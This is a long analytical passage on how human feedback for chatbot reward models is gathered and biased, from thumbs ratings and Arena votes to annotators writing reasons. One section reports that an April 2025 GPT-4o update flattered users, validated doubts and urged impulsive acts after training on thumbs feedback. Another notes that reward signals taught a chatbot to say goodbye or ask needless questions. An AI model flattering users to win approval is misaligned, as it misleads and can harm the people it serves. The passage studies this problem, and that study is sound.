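These shortcuts harm training in different ways. Reinforcement learning often compares several answers to the same prompt, all following the same conversation, so a reward model that relies on the task or the user's mood does little to distinguish them. If it relies on length or friendliness, which vary between answers, training can raise the score by making answers longer or friendlier.

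Nie and colleagues eventually used predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation only as extra scores when selecting answers for a training set, partly because version 12 of their chatbot had failed. A reward model for user conversations scored that version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. Those reward models were trained on annotators' choices, so the failure is evidence against optimizing too heavily for any learned reward, not against using thumbs in particular.

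### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involving thumbs data is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

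The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

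Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause of the problem as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts how much weight it gave the thumbs signal, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained without the signal, which would show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs. Some of the sycophancy was older than the April update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company restored. The new thumbs signal can't explain the March version's behaviour, although OpenAI says it also uses thumbs data more generally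 to shape its models.

It is also unclear whether the users who pressed the thumbs were unrepresentative. People who enjoy flattery may be more likely to press the button, in which case the data would overstate its popularity. Or most users may have liked the flattering answers at the time. The A/B test offers some evidence for the second explanation, since four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A company can count returning users whether or not they rate anything, so the appeal probably extended beyond the people who press thumbs. If so, collecting a thumb from every user would not have prevented the problem.

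Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the favourable results from users. But after the release, its most vocal users immediately volunteered complaints, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

### Who votes on comparison sites

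Volunteers also provide the votes on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the names. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes from tens of millions of pairings shown to visitors. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than about one in five pairings led to a vote. By September 2025 the total had passed 3.5 million votes, according to the investment research site Contrary Research. A vote on Arena is still far more likely than a heart on Meta AI, probably because people visit Arena to compare models.

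The French government runs a similar site. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by its developers, reports that the site's voters are mostly people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruiting through schools and institutions reinforces this. Visitors may also type short, simple prompts to test the models instead of bringing real work. A model that does well on those prompts may do less well in a long conversation about a real task, such as a tax return.

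A few very active users can also have a large influence. *3D Arena* (2025), a site for comparing AI-generated 3D objects, had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of eight votes each. According to the published figures, the 3.7% of users who voted more than 50 times could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of all votes, though the paper presents the distribution as evidence of broad engagement.

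*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) tested whether the mix of voters affects the ranking. The study recruited 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two models at once for at least three turns before judging them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, out of 28 models. The average difference was 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

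If Arena's voters are younger than the public, its ranking would therefore favour models like Magistral Medium. The study didn't survey Arena's voters, so it doesn't establish that they are younger. Its authors also work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are better.

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters favour impressive-looking answers over correct ones. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it also has a commercial interest, and its reviewers' verdicts are human judgments too. Some disagreement is inevitable when people judge style or humour, but Surge AI's examples include votes for answers with factual errors.

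The best-known dispute about Arena is over private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena replied that any developer may test privately, within the site's capacity, and that the advantage is small, about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. New votes can correct the bias from picking a lucky score, but not a bias in who visits the site.

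Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts. Arena objected that the test is scored by a language model rather than by human votes. The result suggests that developers can tune a model to the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write, but it doesn't show how much this would help the model win those visitors' votes.

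### Parallels with product reviews

Shopping sites have collected volunteered ratings for much longer. Their star ratings often form a J shape, with some one-star reviews, few in the middle and many five-star ones. Two kinds of selection help explain this. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which reduces the number of low ratings, and buyers with mild opinions seldom bother to write a review, which reduces the number of middling ones.

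Chatbot users with mild opinions probably stay silent too, but thumbs and hearts can't record the J-shaped distribution found in product reviews, because thumbs have no middle option and hearts have no negative one. Positive ratings may also be less dominant than in product reviews, because buyers choose a product after reading about it, whereas chatbot users can't inspect an answer before asking for it. Reviews are also public, and the ratings already posted influence who adds another. A thumbs up is usually private, and Arena's voters don't know which models they are judging.

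Ratings of an unchanged product tend to fall over time. Researchers have mostly attributed this to a change in who writes the reviews. Early buyers, for instance, tend to like a product more than later ones. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether ratings of unchanged AI models also fall on Arena. They analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of such models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

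Part of the rise came from new voters, whose first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived. The same voters also became more likely to do so over time, by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by a code derived from their network address, so some voters may be several people sharing a connection. Still, the result suggests that the standard would shift even if the group of raters stayed the same.

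The rankings were more stable. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, the stronger model of each pair won just as often at the end of the period as at the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a single answer against a mental standard that rises as AI improves, but can compare two answers without one. If they are right, rising expectations distort thumbs ratings more than comparisons. A rise in thumbs-down ratings could mean that a chatbot has got worse, that different people are rating it, or that the same people now expect more.

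### Signals that take no extra effort

Companies can avoid asking for feedback altogether by recording what users do anyway. Every answer in a log either leads to another message within ten minutes or doesn't, so Nie and colleagues could label all of them for continuation, while only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's answers has a heart. Logged actions also include people who would never press a feedback button. They are harder to interpret, though, because satisfied and dissatisfied users can do the same thing for different reasons:

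| Action | Why a satisfied user might do it | Why a dissatisfied user might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer | To use it in a document | To show someone the mistake |
| Regenerate the answer | To see another version of a poem | To replace a wrong answer |
| Send another message | To continue an enjoyable chat | To correct the chatbot |
| Leave | The answer was all they needed | They gave up |

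A missing action is even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that copying provides no definite negative examples, since a user can find an answer useful without copying it. They assume that a user who copies an answer is satisfied, but someone might copy a mistake to complain about it. They simulated the copying from existing ratings, so their experiments can't measure how often that happens.

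Some logged actions are still useful. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the chatbot versions that scored better on predicted continuation were largely the same ones that scored better on their main preference reward model. That reward model was also meant to reward engaging conversation, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that people use for work. Signals that arrive much later, such as whether a user is still active after a week, may better reflect lasting satisfaction, but Han and colleagues warn that they are hard to predict from a single answer.

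Different signals can also push training in opposite directions. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and training on hearts taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye. Training on whether the user continues the conversation would reward anything that prompts another message, including unnecessary questions.

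## Who drops out when a written reason is asked for

Asking for a written reason can make people less likely to answer the question that comes with it, even when the reason is optional. *How Much is a Box?* (Luebker, 2021) measured this on Lohnspiegel, a German website where visitors enter details of their job to get a salary comparison. Between December 2019 and March 2020, the site asked 22,306 visitors, before showing their results, whether they would recommend their own occupation to a young person. They could pick one of four answers, from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not", choose to proceed to the results without answering, or press "continue" without picking anything.

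The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of three versions. Some saw the question alone. Others saw it with a one-line comment box on the same page, where they could give reasons in a few keywords "if you would like". The rest answered the question first and saw the same box on the next page.

| | No box | Box on same page | Box on next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the main question | 80.5% | 54.3% | 79.6% |
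| Chose to proceed without answering | 16.6% | 42.0% | 17.5% |
| Pressed "continue" with nothing selected | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Quit | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrote a meaningful comment | – | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Said "yes", among those who answered | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Said "definitely", among those who answered | 32% | 32% | 31% |

When the box for a written reason was on the same page as the question, the site got a third fewer answers. Nearly all the visitors this deterred stayed on the site and chose the option to proceed without answering, which was the easiest way past the page. Luebker explains this as satisficing: a page with a box looks like more work, and people can pick the refusal option without reading the question.

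Visitors had already answered the main question when they reached the box on the next page, so the box couldn't affect their answers. On the first page, 0.8% of visitors quit. Another 1.5% quit when they reached the box, but the site still had their answers to the main question.

Luebker also calculated that for each meaningful comment, the same-page box led to about 3.7 missing answers to the main question and 0.1 extra break-offs, while the next-page box led to 0.2 extra break-offs. At those rates, collecting 500 meaningful comments would mean about 1,850 missing answers and 50 extra break-offs with the box on the same page, or 100 extra break-offs with the box on the next page.

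The lost answers seem to have caused little bias. Among visitors who answered, 76% said "yes" without a text box and 75% with one on the same page, and the groups were large enough that a true fall of more than about two points is unlikely. The share of "definitely" answers didn't change, so the people who still answered weren't mainly those with strong feelings. Perhaps many visitors skipped the question before forming an opinion. But annotators who have read two long answers usually have a preference by the time they reach the text box, so their decision to skip is more likely to depend on that preference.

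### If the reason is compulsory

Luebker deliberately kept the box small and optional, reasoning that if a gentle request drove people away, a more demanding one should too. The experiment supports the idea that a compulsory box would drive people away, but it can't show how large the effect would be. About 92% of the visitors who were offered a box wrote nothing in it. If a reason were required, each of them would have to write one, type nonsense or leave.

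If the site had kept the same-page box as it was but counted only answers that came with a meaningful reason, it would have had at most 527 usable answers, compared with 5,989 from a group of the same size that saw no box. That is close to a worst case, because some visitors would have written a reason if they had to. In other surveys that Luebker reviews, 68% to 84% of respondents gave meaningful answers to similar requests.

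Paid annotators are probably more like those respondents, and chatbot users are probably more like Lohnspiegel's visitors, who had come for something else and were waiting to get it.

When the box for a written reason was on the next page, 1.1% of visitors typed something meaningless, such as random letters, compared with 0.6% when it was beside the question. Luebker suspects that some people who saw the box on its own page thought they had to fill it in.

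### Who writes a reason

The effect of the box depended on the device. Luebker reports this as odds ratios from a model that also accounts for age, sex and education, so turning them into percentages means choosing a type of visitor. These are the model's predictions for men under 25 with the lowest level of schooling:

| | Computer | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the main question, no box | 78% | 80% |
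| Answers the main question, box on same page | 55% | 48% |
| Quits, no box | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Quits, box on same page | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Quits, box on next page | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The same-page box reduced the answer rate by about 23 percentage points on computers and 32 on smartphones. The effect on quitting is less clear. The next-page box multiplied the odds of quitting by 3.5 on smartphones and 2.4 on computers, but smartphone users started from a lower rate, so the increase was about three percentage points on both. There were too few tablet users to draw firm conclusions about quitting.

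Yet smartphone users were also more likely to write a comment (9.0%, compared with 5.3% of people on computers). Luebker had expected the opposite, and suggests that a comment box on a small screen may split people into those who complete everything and those who skip everything. Smartphone users made up 38% of visitors but wrote about half of the meaningful comments. Their comments were about a third shorter but covered as many themes.

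The odds of writing a meaningful comment were twice as high for visitors aged 55 or over as for those under 25, and slightly higher for women than for men. If the site had kept only the answers with reasons, its data would have overrepresented older visitors and smartphone users, two groups that overlap little.

Education predicts less reliably who will give a written reason. Several earlier studies found that people with more schooling are more willing to answer open questions, and *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* links missing answers to people's ability and motivation to answer in their own words. On Lohnspiegel, visitors with a master's degree or doctorate had 38% higher odds of answering the main question than those with the least schooling, but they were no more likely to write a comment. Schooling may well matter more for explaining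 why one legal summary is better than another than for writing a few keywords about one's own job.

There is less evidence on how language affects dropout. Some projects screen for language at recruitment, before anyone can drop out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, which excluded people who would have struggled to explain themselves in English.

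### The case that optional questions do no harm

Before Luebker's experiment, survey researchers mostly weren't worried about optional follow-ups. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, argue that surveys should include more of them. The answers can reveal misread questions and even coding errors. In one of their own studies, comments showed that someone had reversed the codes for people willing and unwilling to take part. They write that optional follow-ups are "unlikely" to have a negative effect on survey response. They add that the chance to speak freely might motivate people, though they call this largely untested.

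Their view holds up fairly well for a text box on its own page. Luebker considers losing one visitor in forty acceptable, but still recommends using such questions selectively. The view holds up badly for a box beside the question, which more than doubled the refusal rate even though no one had to write anything.

The earlier reassurance came partly from experiments too small to detect the harm. Neuert and Lenzner (2019) gave two groups of 120 people a questionnaire with either 13 or 21 requests for explanations. In the group with fewer requests, 13.0% quit, compared with 18.4% in the group with more. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the extra requests did not undermine the quality of the answers. Luebker calculated that if those were the true rates, a study of that size had only a 21% chance of producing a significant difference. Reaching the standard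 80% would take about 700 people per group.

Small effects on quitting are easy to miss because so few people quit. At Lohnspiegel's rates, about one person in a group of 120 would quit without a text box, and about three would quit with one on the next page. In Scanlon (2019), which had about 2,500 people in each group, quitting rose from 0.7% to 1.3% when the survey included follow-up questions. Luebker calculated that the study had about an even chance of detecting such a difference. Its follow-up questions also offered fixed options instead of a text box.

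In a later randomised experiment, reported in *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys*, Hadler (2025) asked the same questions with and without open-ended follow-ups. Here too, more people quit when given the follow-ups, and people more often went back to earlier questions and changed their answers. In most cases, though, the follow-ups didn't change how people thought about the questions or what they answered.

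Those findings are compatible, because if ten people change from "yes" to "no" and ten others change from "no" to "yes", the totals stay the same. Such changes may not matter in a survey that estimates what share of a population holds a view. But a reward model learns from each judgment about a specific pair of answers, so the changes could still add noise to its training data.

### When dropout looks like a change of mind

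In both experiments, the remaining responses looked much like those from people who saw no box, but that doesn't always happen. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) describes an experiment in which explaining a view on gun rights appeared to reduce people's support for them.

*Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, a magazine article by Collins, describes a study in which researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, asked half of them to write an explanation, and then asked both groups for their position again. In the group asked to explain, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody quit in the other group.

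A hypothetical example shows how this dropout produces a false result. Suppose two groups each start with 100 people, 50 of whom oppose gun control. In the group that writes nothing, everyone stays, so opposition remains at 50%. In the group asked to explain their views, 36 people quit, 26 of them opponents. That leaves 24 opponents and 40 supporters, so opposition falls to 37.5%. Comparing the remaining people in each group suggests that explaining led an eighth of people to stop opposing gun control, although nobody changed their mind.

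A researcher can catch this error by looking at the answers the remaining 64 people gave before they wrote anything, when 37.5% of them were already opposed. This check only works if the researcher records people's judgments before asking for a reason. If a form accepts a preference only together with an explanation, there is no record of what the people who gave up would have chosen.

Zhou and Fishbach found that 30% to 50% of participants quit in several standard types of online psychology experiment. They also deliberately used dropout to produce absurd results. In one example, people who imagined putting on eyeliner reported weighing less than people who imagined using aftershave, because different proportions of men and women had quit each task. According to Collins, women made up 43% of those who finished the eyeliner task and 30% of those who finished the aftershave task.

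In another of their false findings, people who recalled many happy events rated the task as easier than people who recalled a few, presumably because those who found it hard to think of many had already quit. Similarly, a developer who asks annotators at the end of a project whether writing reasons was difficult will hear mostly from those who could manage it.

### Whether the careful people stay

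A demanding writing task can make more people quit and still leave a larger share of careless answers among those who stay. Joe and Leif (2020) repeated a published experiment and reported the results in *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Some participants wrote about three things they had done in the past week, while others wrote about three occasions when something they needed was scarce. Many more people quit when given the scarcity topic, which was harder. Among those who stayed, 23.4% of those with the scarcity topic wrote answers that ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% of those with the easier topic.

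The two bloggers think honest participants quit when they couldn't remember three suitable occasions, while people who only wanted the payment typed anything and carried on. The careless participants also answered the later questions erratically. This was enough to produce a difference between the groups that resembled the original study's effect.

One of the bloggers classified the written answers knowing which group each came from, which could have biased the classification, although most cases were obvious, such as a single word where the task called for a detailed account. The original researchers replied that poor answers were equally common in both groups, and that someone making up an answer might also find the narrower topic harder.

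Reducing dropout doesn't necessarily make it equal across writing topics. Collins reports that Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people in advance why quitting harms a study and having them type a promise to answer open-ended questions. Joe and Leif tried a similar approach with 2,101 people, whom they warned about a tedious task and required to do it before the writing began. Far fewer people quit afterwards, but many more still quit on the harder topic than on the easier one.

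If preference labelling works the same way, requiring a written reason could cause annotators who can't honestly put their preferences into words to drop out, while those who type "more detailed and helpful" every time stay.

### Reasons in AI preference data

Developers who collect reasons usually discard some judgments, though often not because the reason was poor. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first openly released general-purpose preference dataset with human-written reasons. Annotators rated two answers on several scales, chose one and justified the choice. Three to five people were supposed to judge each pair.

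Fewer than 10% of pairs in the dataset had fewer than three usable judgments, because annotators skipped pairs they couldn't rate effectively or marked both answers as invalid. Some annotators may have skipped a pair because they had a preference but couldn't explain it. To distinguish these skips from the others, a second group of annotators would have to judge the same pairs without giving reasons.

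The researchers then removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators still disagreed too much after the most unusual judgments were dropped. They also left out of training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average score rounded to zero, meaning neither answer clearly won. This left 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw judgments to 0.88. Since the rise comes from deleting disagreements, it isn't evidence that having to give reasons made people judge more carefully.

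For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia's larger 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any annotator marked neither answer as valid. They released the pairs without a clear winner but did not train reward models on them.

The written reasons did not make reward models more accurate in tests by Wang and colleagues. One type of model scored 88.1% on a standard test when trained to write a justification before naming the better answer, and 90.0% when trained only to name the better answer. Other types, trained on the ratings and choices without the reasons, scored up to 94.1%. A developer who wants only a more accurate reward model may therefore gain little by asking for reasons and losing the annotators who leave as a result.

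Written reasons can still help reviewers check annotators' work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a project in which 16 annotators compared long research reports and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice. The project used these sentences only for auditing and quality control, not for training. But reasons used this way can affect what a model learns if a reviewer discards a choice because the reason given for it is poor.

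Discarding choices with poor reasons can bias the data, just as it can when users stay silent. Suppose 600 annotators prefer answer A for its tone and 400 prefer answer B because it avoids a factual error. An error is easy to point to, so 90% of B's supporters write an acceptable reason, compared with 70% of A's. This leaves 420 choices for A and 360 for B, so A's share falls from 60% to 54%. Unlike when users stay silent, the developer still has the discarded choices and can check whether they favour one kind of answer.

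Asking for reasons can also remove a whole class of judgments when it is unclear what would count as a reason for them. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), researchers asked people to label the sentiment of texts and mark the words that led them to each label. They discarded the neutral texts because it is unclear which words would justify calling a text neutral. The equivalent in preference data is a tie, since an annotator has little to point to when two answers seem equally good.

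None of these projects randomly assigned annotators to give preferences with or without a compulsory reason and then counted who left. *ER-Test* (2022) comes closer than the preference datasets because it timed crowdworkers who labelled items, explained labels or did both, though it didn't study preferences between answers. The researchers also paid more for the longer task, 35 cents an item instead of 25, and removed workers who submitted empty or low-effort responses. Those steps made the timings more reliable, but they would also hide much of the dropout that requiring a reason might cause.

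Most labelling teams are too small for such an experiment. Detecting a rise in quitting as small as the one on the next page of the Lohnspiegel survey would take about 1,300 people per group. The project on research reports had 16 annotators, and InstructGPT had about 40. Nvidia's 2025 dataset had enough, with more than 6,400, but all of them had to give reasons, so there was no comparison group.

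## How having to give a reason changes the judgment

Annotators who stay and write a reason may still choose differently because they have to write it. Researchers use the word reactivity for a change in a judgment caused by the way someone asks for it. The follow-up questions in Hadler's survey experiment didn't change people's answers in most cases. But psychologists have found large changes when people explain their tastes, and computer scientists have found large improvements when people quote evidence for a factual judgment.

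### Jams, courses and posters

The best-known evidence that giving reasons distorts judgments is a strawberry jam experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In it, 49 students tasted five jams that ranged in quality, according to trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. As a control, the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

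The researchers then compared each group's ratings with the experts'. The correlation was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their subject and 0.11 for those who explained their views on the jams, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

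In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think these choices were worse because analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, and evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

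People often can't say exactly why they like something, so they look for reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone might like a Monet painting at first sight but find it easier to say that the colours are dull and a haystack is a boring subject. They may then adopt the lower opinion that those reasons imply.

Having to give a reason could reverse a preference label by changing how much weight the annotator gives each quality. Suppose an annotator thinks answer A beats answer B by two points on tone, while B beats A by three points on coverage. The annotator normally gives tone a weight of 0.7 and coverage a weight of 0.3, so A leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If looking for a reason evens out the weights, because coverage is easier to write about, A's lead becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The annotator still sees the same strengths in both answers, but A's chance of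 winning under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 62% to 38%.

People who disagree with experts about jam may just have different tastes, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people were happy with what they chose. They showed 43 women five posters: two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous pictures, two of them of cats. One group wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and picked one to take home.

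| | Wrote about something else | Wrote about the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1–9) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home a painting | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

Writing about the posters reduced the gap between the two kinds from about three points to about half a point. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn that people only slightly prefer the paintings.

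The researchers telephoned the women an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. They asked whether each woman still had her poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it. On average, the women who had written about the posters answered about half a standard deviation less favourably. Yet just before choosing, they had rated the posters they then picked at least as highly as the other women had rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded from memory and the women's usual taste returned.

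If preferences for chatbot answers behave the same way, a label recorded right after an annotator writes a reason could reflect a temporary opinion. But the study was small, and its result may not apply to chatbot answers, because people keep a poster up for weeks but often use a chatbot's answer only once.

### When someone will read the reason

The women in the poster study knew that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter put the sheets in a bin before the women rated anything. Nobody watched them choose their posters either, so a wish to impress a reader is unlikely to explain the change in their preferences. But someone usually reads an annotator's written reason, and may reject the judgment if the reason is poor.

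People tend to favour a product that is clearly better than one of its rivals, or one that is a compromise between two extremes. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that both tendencies were stronger among consumers who expected to justify their decisions to others. Each kind of product is easy to justify, with an argument such as "it costs the same as that one and lasts longer".

Both effects need a third option, so neither can arise when annotators compare only two answers. They could arise when annotators rank several answers at once, as the InstructGPT contractors did. An answer might move up the ranking because the batch includes a worse version of it.

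An audience can also make people more careful. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, concludes that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgment. People tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves.

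Labelling projects meet only some of these conditions. Annotators know from the start that they will have to explain their choices, which should help. But they have also read the guidelines, and if those favour thorough answers, annotators can guess which choice the reviewer is most likely to accept.

### Doubts about the jam study

Newell and Shanks, who are sceptical of claims about unconscious influences on decisions, raise two main objections to the jam study. The first is that the students' reasons closely matched their ratings, so the students knew what their ratings were based on, even if experts would have judged the jams differently. For example, a student who wrote that a jam was pleasantly fruity also rated it highly. The MIT Press Reader adds that the students may have made their reasons and ratings match because they thought the researchers would check for consistency.

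The second objection is that the students may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes, because most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any. Five students in an early version of the experiment wrote their reasons after each jam, and they agreed more with the experts. Five is too few to prove anything, but if memory was the problem, the effect may be smaller for annotators, who can reread both answers while they write.

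Overlapping teams ran the jam, course and poster studies, and two of the three had fewer than 50 participants. No independent team appears to have repeated the jam experiment. Researchers have much more thoroughly tested the bolder idea that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. Participants weren't asked to write reasons, so the result doesn't contradict the jam study, but it is evidence against a general rule that thinking harms decisions.

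Forcing people to think longer than they want may still do harm. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes an experiment by Payne and colleagues in which people who had to deliberate for a fixed time chose worse than people who could stop when they liked. Those who set their own pace did as well as people who were distracted. A minimum length for written reasons, such as the ten words in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, could have a similar effect if an annotator with one good reason has to look for a second. This is only a possibility, because Payne's experiment measured thinking time, not writing.

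Giving reasons seems less likely to distort people's judgments when they know the subject well. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. The less knowledgeable people more often thought of conflicting reasons. Newell and Shanks report that experienced doctors who worked through complex cases with a structured tool were 50% more accurate than when they gave an immediate diagnosis, but novice doctors became less accurate. Requiring a reason may therefore improve a lawyer's choice between two contracts but worsen a layperson's.

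### When quoting evidence improves accuracy

The strongest evidence that giving reasons helps comes from an experiment in which people judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reported the experiment, and *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analysed it further.

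The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, to judge 700 web pages. In one version of the task, workers read a description of what someone was looking for and rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Five workers judged each page in each version, giving 3,500 judgments for each. A third version, in which workers reviewed each other's judgments, brought the total to about 10,000.

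The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the ratings with existing judgments from TREC, a search evaluation programme run by the US standards agency. They ignored the copied sentences, so any improvement came from asking raters to copy them.

| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker, three grades of relevance | 47% | 64% |
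| Accuracy of a majority of five workers, relevant or not | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

One worker who supplied an excerpt was nearly as accurate as the majority vote of five who didn't. The researchers had expected excerpts to double the time each rating took, and in a pilot they had paid ten cents for a rating with an excerpt and five cents for a rating alone. But experienced workers were almost as fast with excerpts as without, so in the main experiment they paid five cents for both.

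The time figures cover only workers who completed at least 20 tasks. These workers were 8% of the total but made about half the judgments. Newcomers took much longer in both versions, and they sped up more slowly when they had to find an excerpt.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Finding an excerpt makes people think about the judgment, and it removes the benefit of cheating. A worker paid per page earns more by clicking at random, but inventing a plausible excerpt for a random rating should take at least as much effort as doing the job properly.

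Some of the improvement could also come from differences in who did each version of the task. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that, because both versions paid the same, some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked slower. If careless workers left and careful ones stayed, accuracy would rise even if no one judged differently. The researchers found that experienced workers did a similar share of both versions, and that accuracy rose for experienced and inexperienced workers alike. Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the slower-looking version could still have had fewer careless workers in both groups. The analysis of experience also used only 43% of the data, because the rest had been lost.

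Excerpts also made it easier for a second worker to check the first. In the third version of the task, reviewers saw the page, the first worker's rating and the excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating and explained why. The first workers were wrong about 22% of the pages. Reviewers reduced this to about 4% and introduced no new errors.

The researchers also tried discarding a rating when the worker's excerpt differed from the ones other workers had copied. This raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%, but a later study by some of the same researchers found that it reduced accuracy. A worker who copies an unusual passage may be careless or may have found something the others missed.

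### Why the results differ

Asking for reasons lowered agreement with experts in the jam experiment and raised it in the web-page experiment. The tasks differed in several ways that could plausibly reverse the effect, so the results don't contradict each other.

The web-page workers had more to gain from paying attention than the students did. About 54% of the pages were relevant, so a worker could have been right that often by always answering "relevant". Workers who gave only a rating were right 65% of the time, which suggests that many barely read the pages. Workers who had to copy a supporting sentence had to look for one. The students had already tasted the jams, and writing about them provided no new information.

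A quoted passage is also easier to check than a written argument, and it leaves less room for invention. Kutlu and colleagues describe two studies of free-form reasons with less encouraging results. In an image-labelling study, asking for justifications did not by itself make workers more accurate. In a study of a language task, workers became more accurate when they justified their answers and then reconsidered them in light of an opposing argument, but the justifications cost so much that the same budget would have been better spent on more labels without them.

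Some judgments can't be supported with a quotation. About 10% of the time, workers typed a standard sentence saying that the text hadn't helped them decide, which the researchers allowed for pages whose important content was visual. Some workers used it for irrelevant pages instead, and others wrote "N/A", because no single passage can prove that a page lacks the information someone wants. Preference judgments often have the same problem, since an annotator can't quote a missing warning or the overall tone of an answer.

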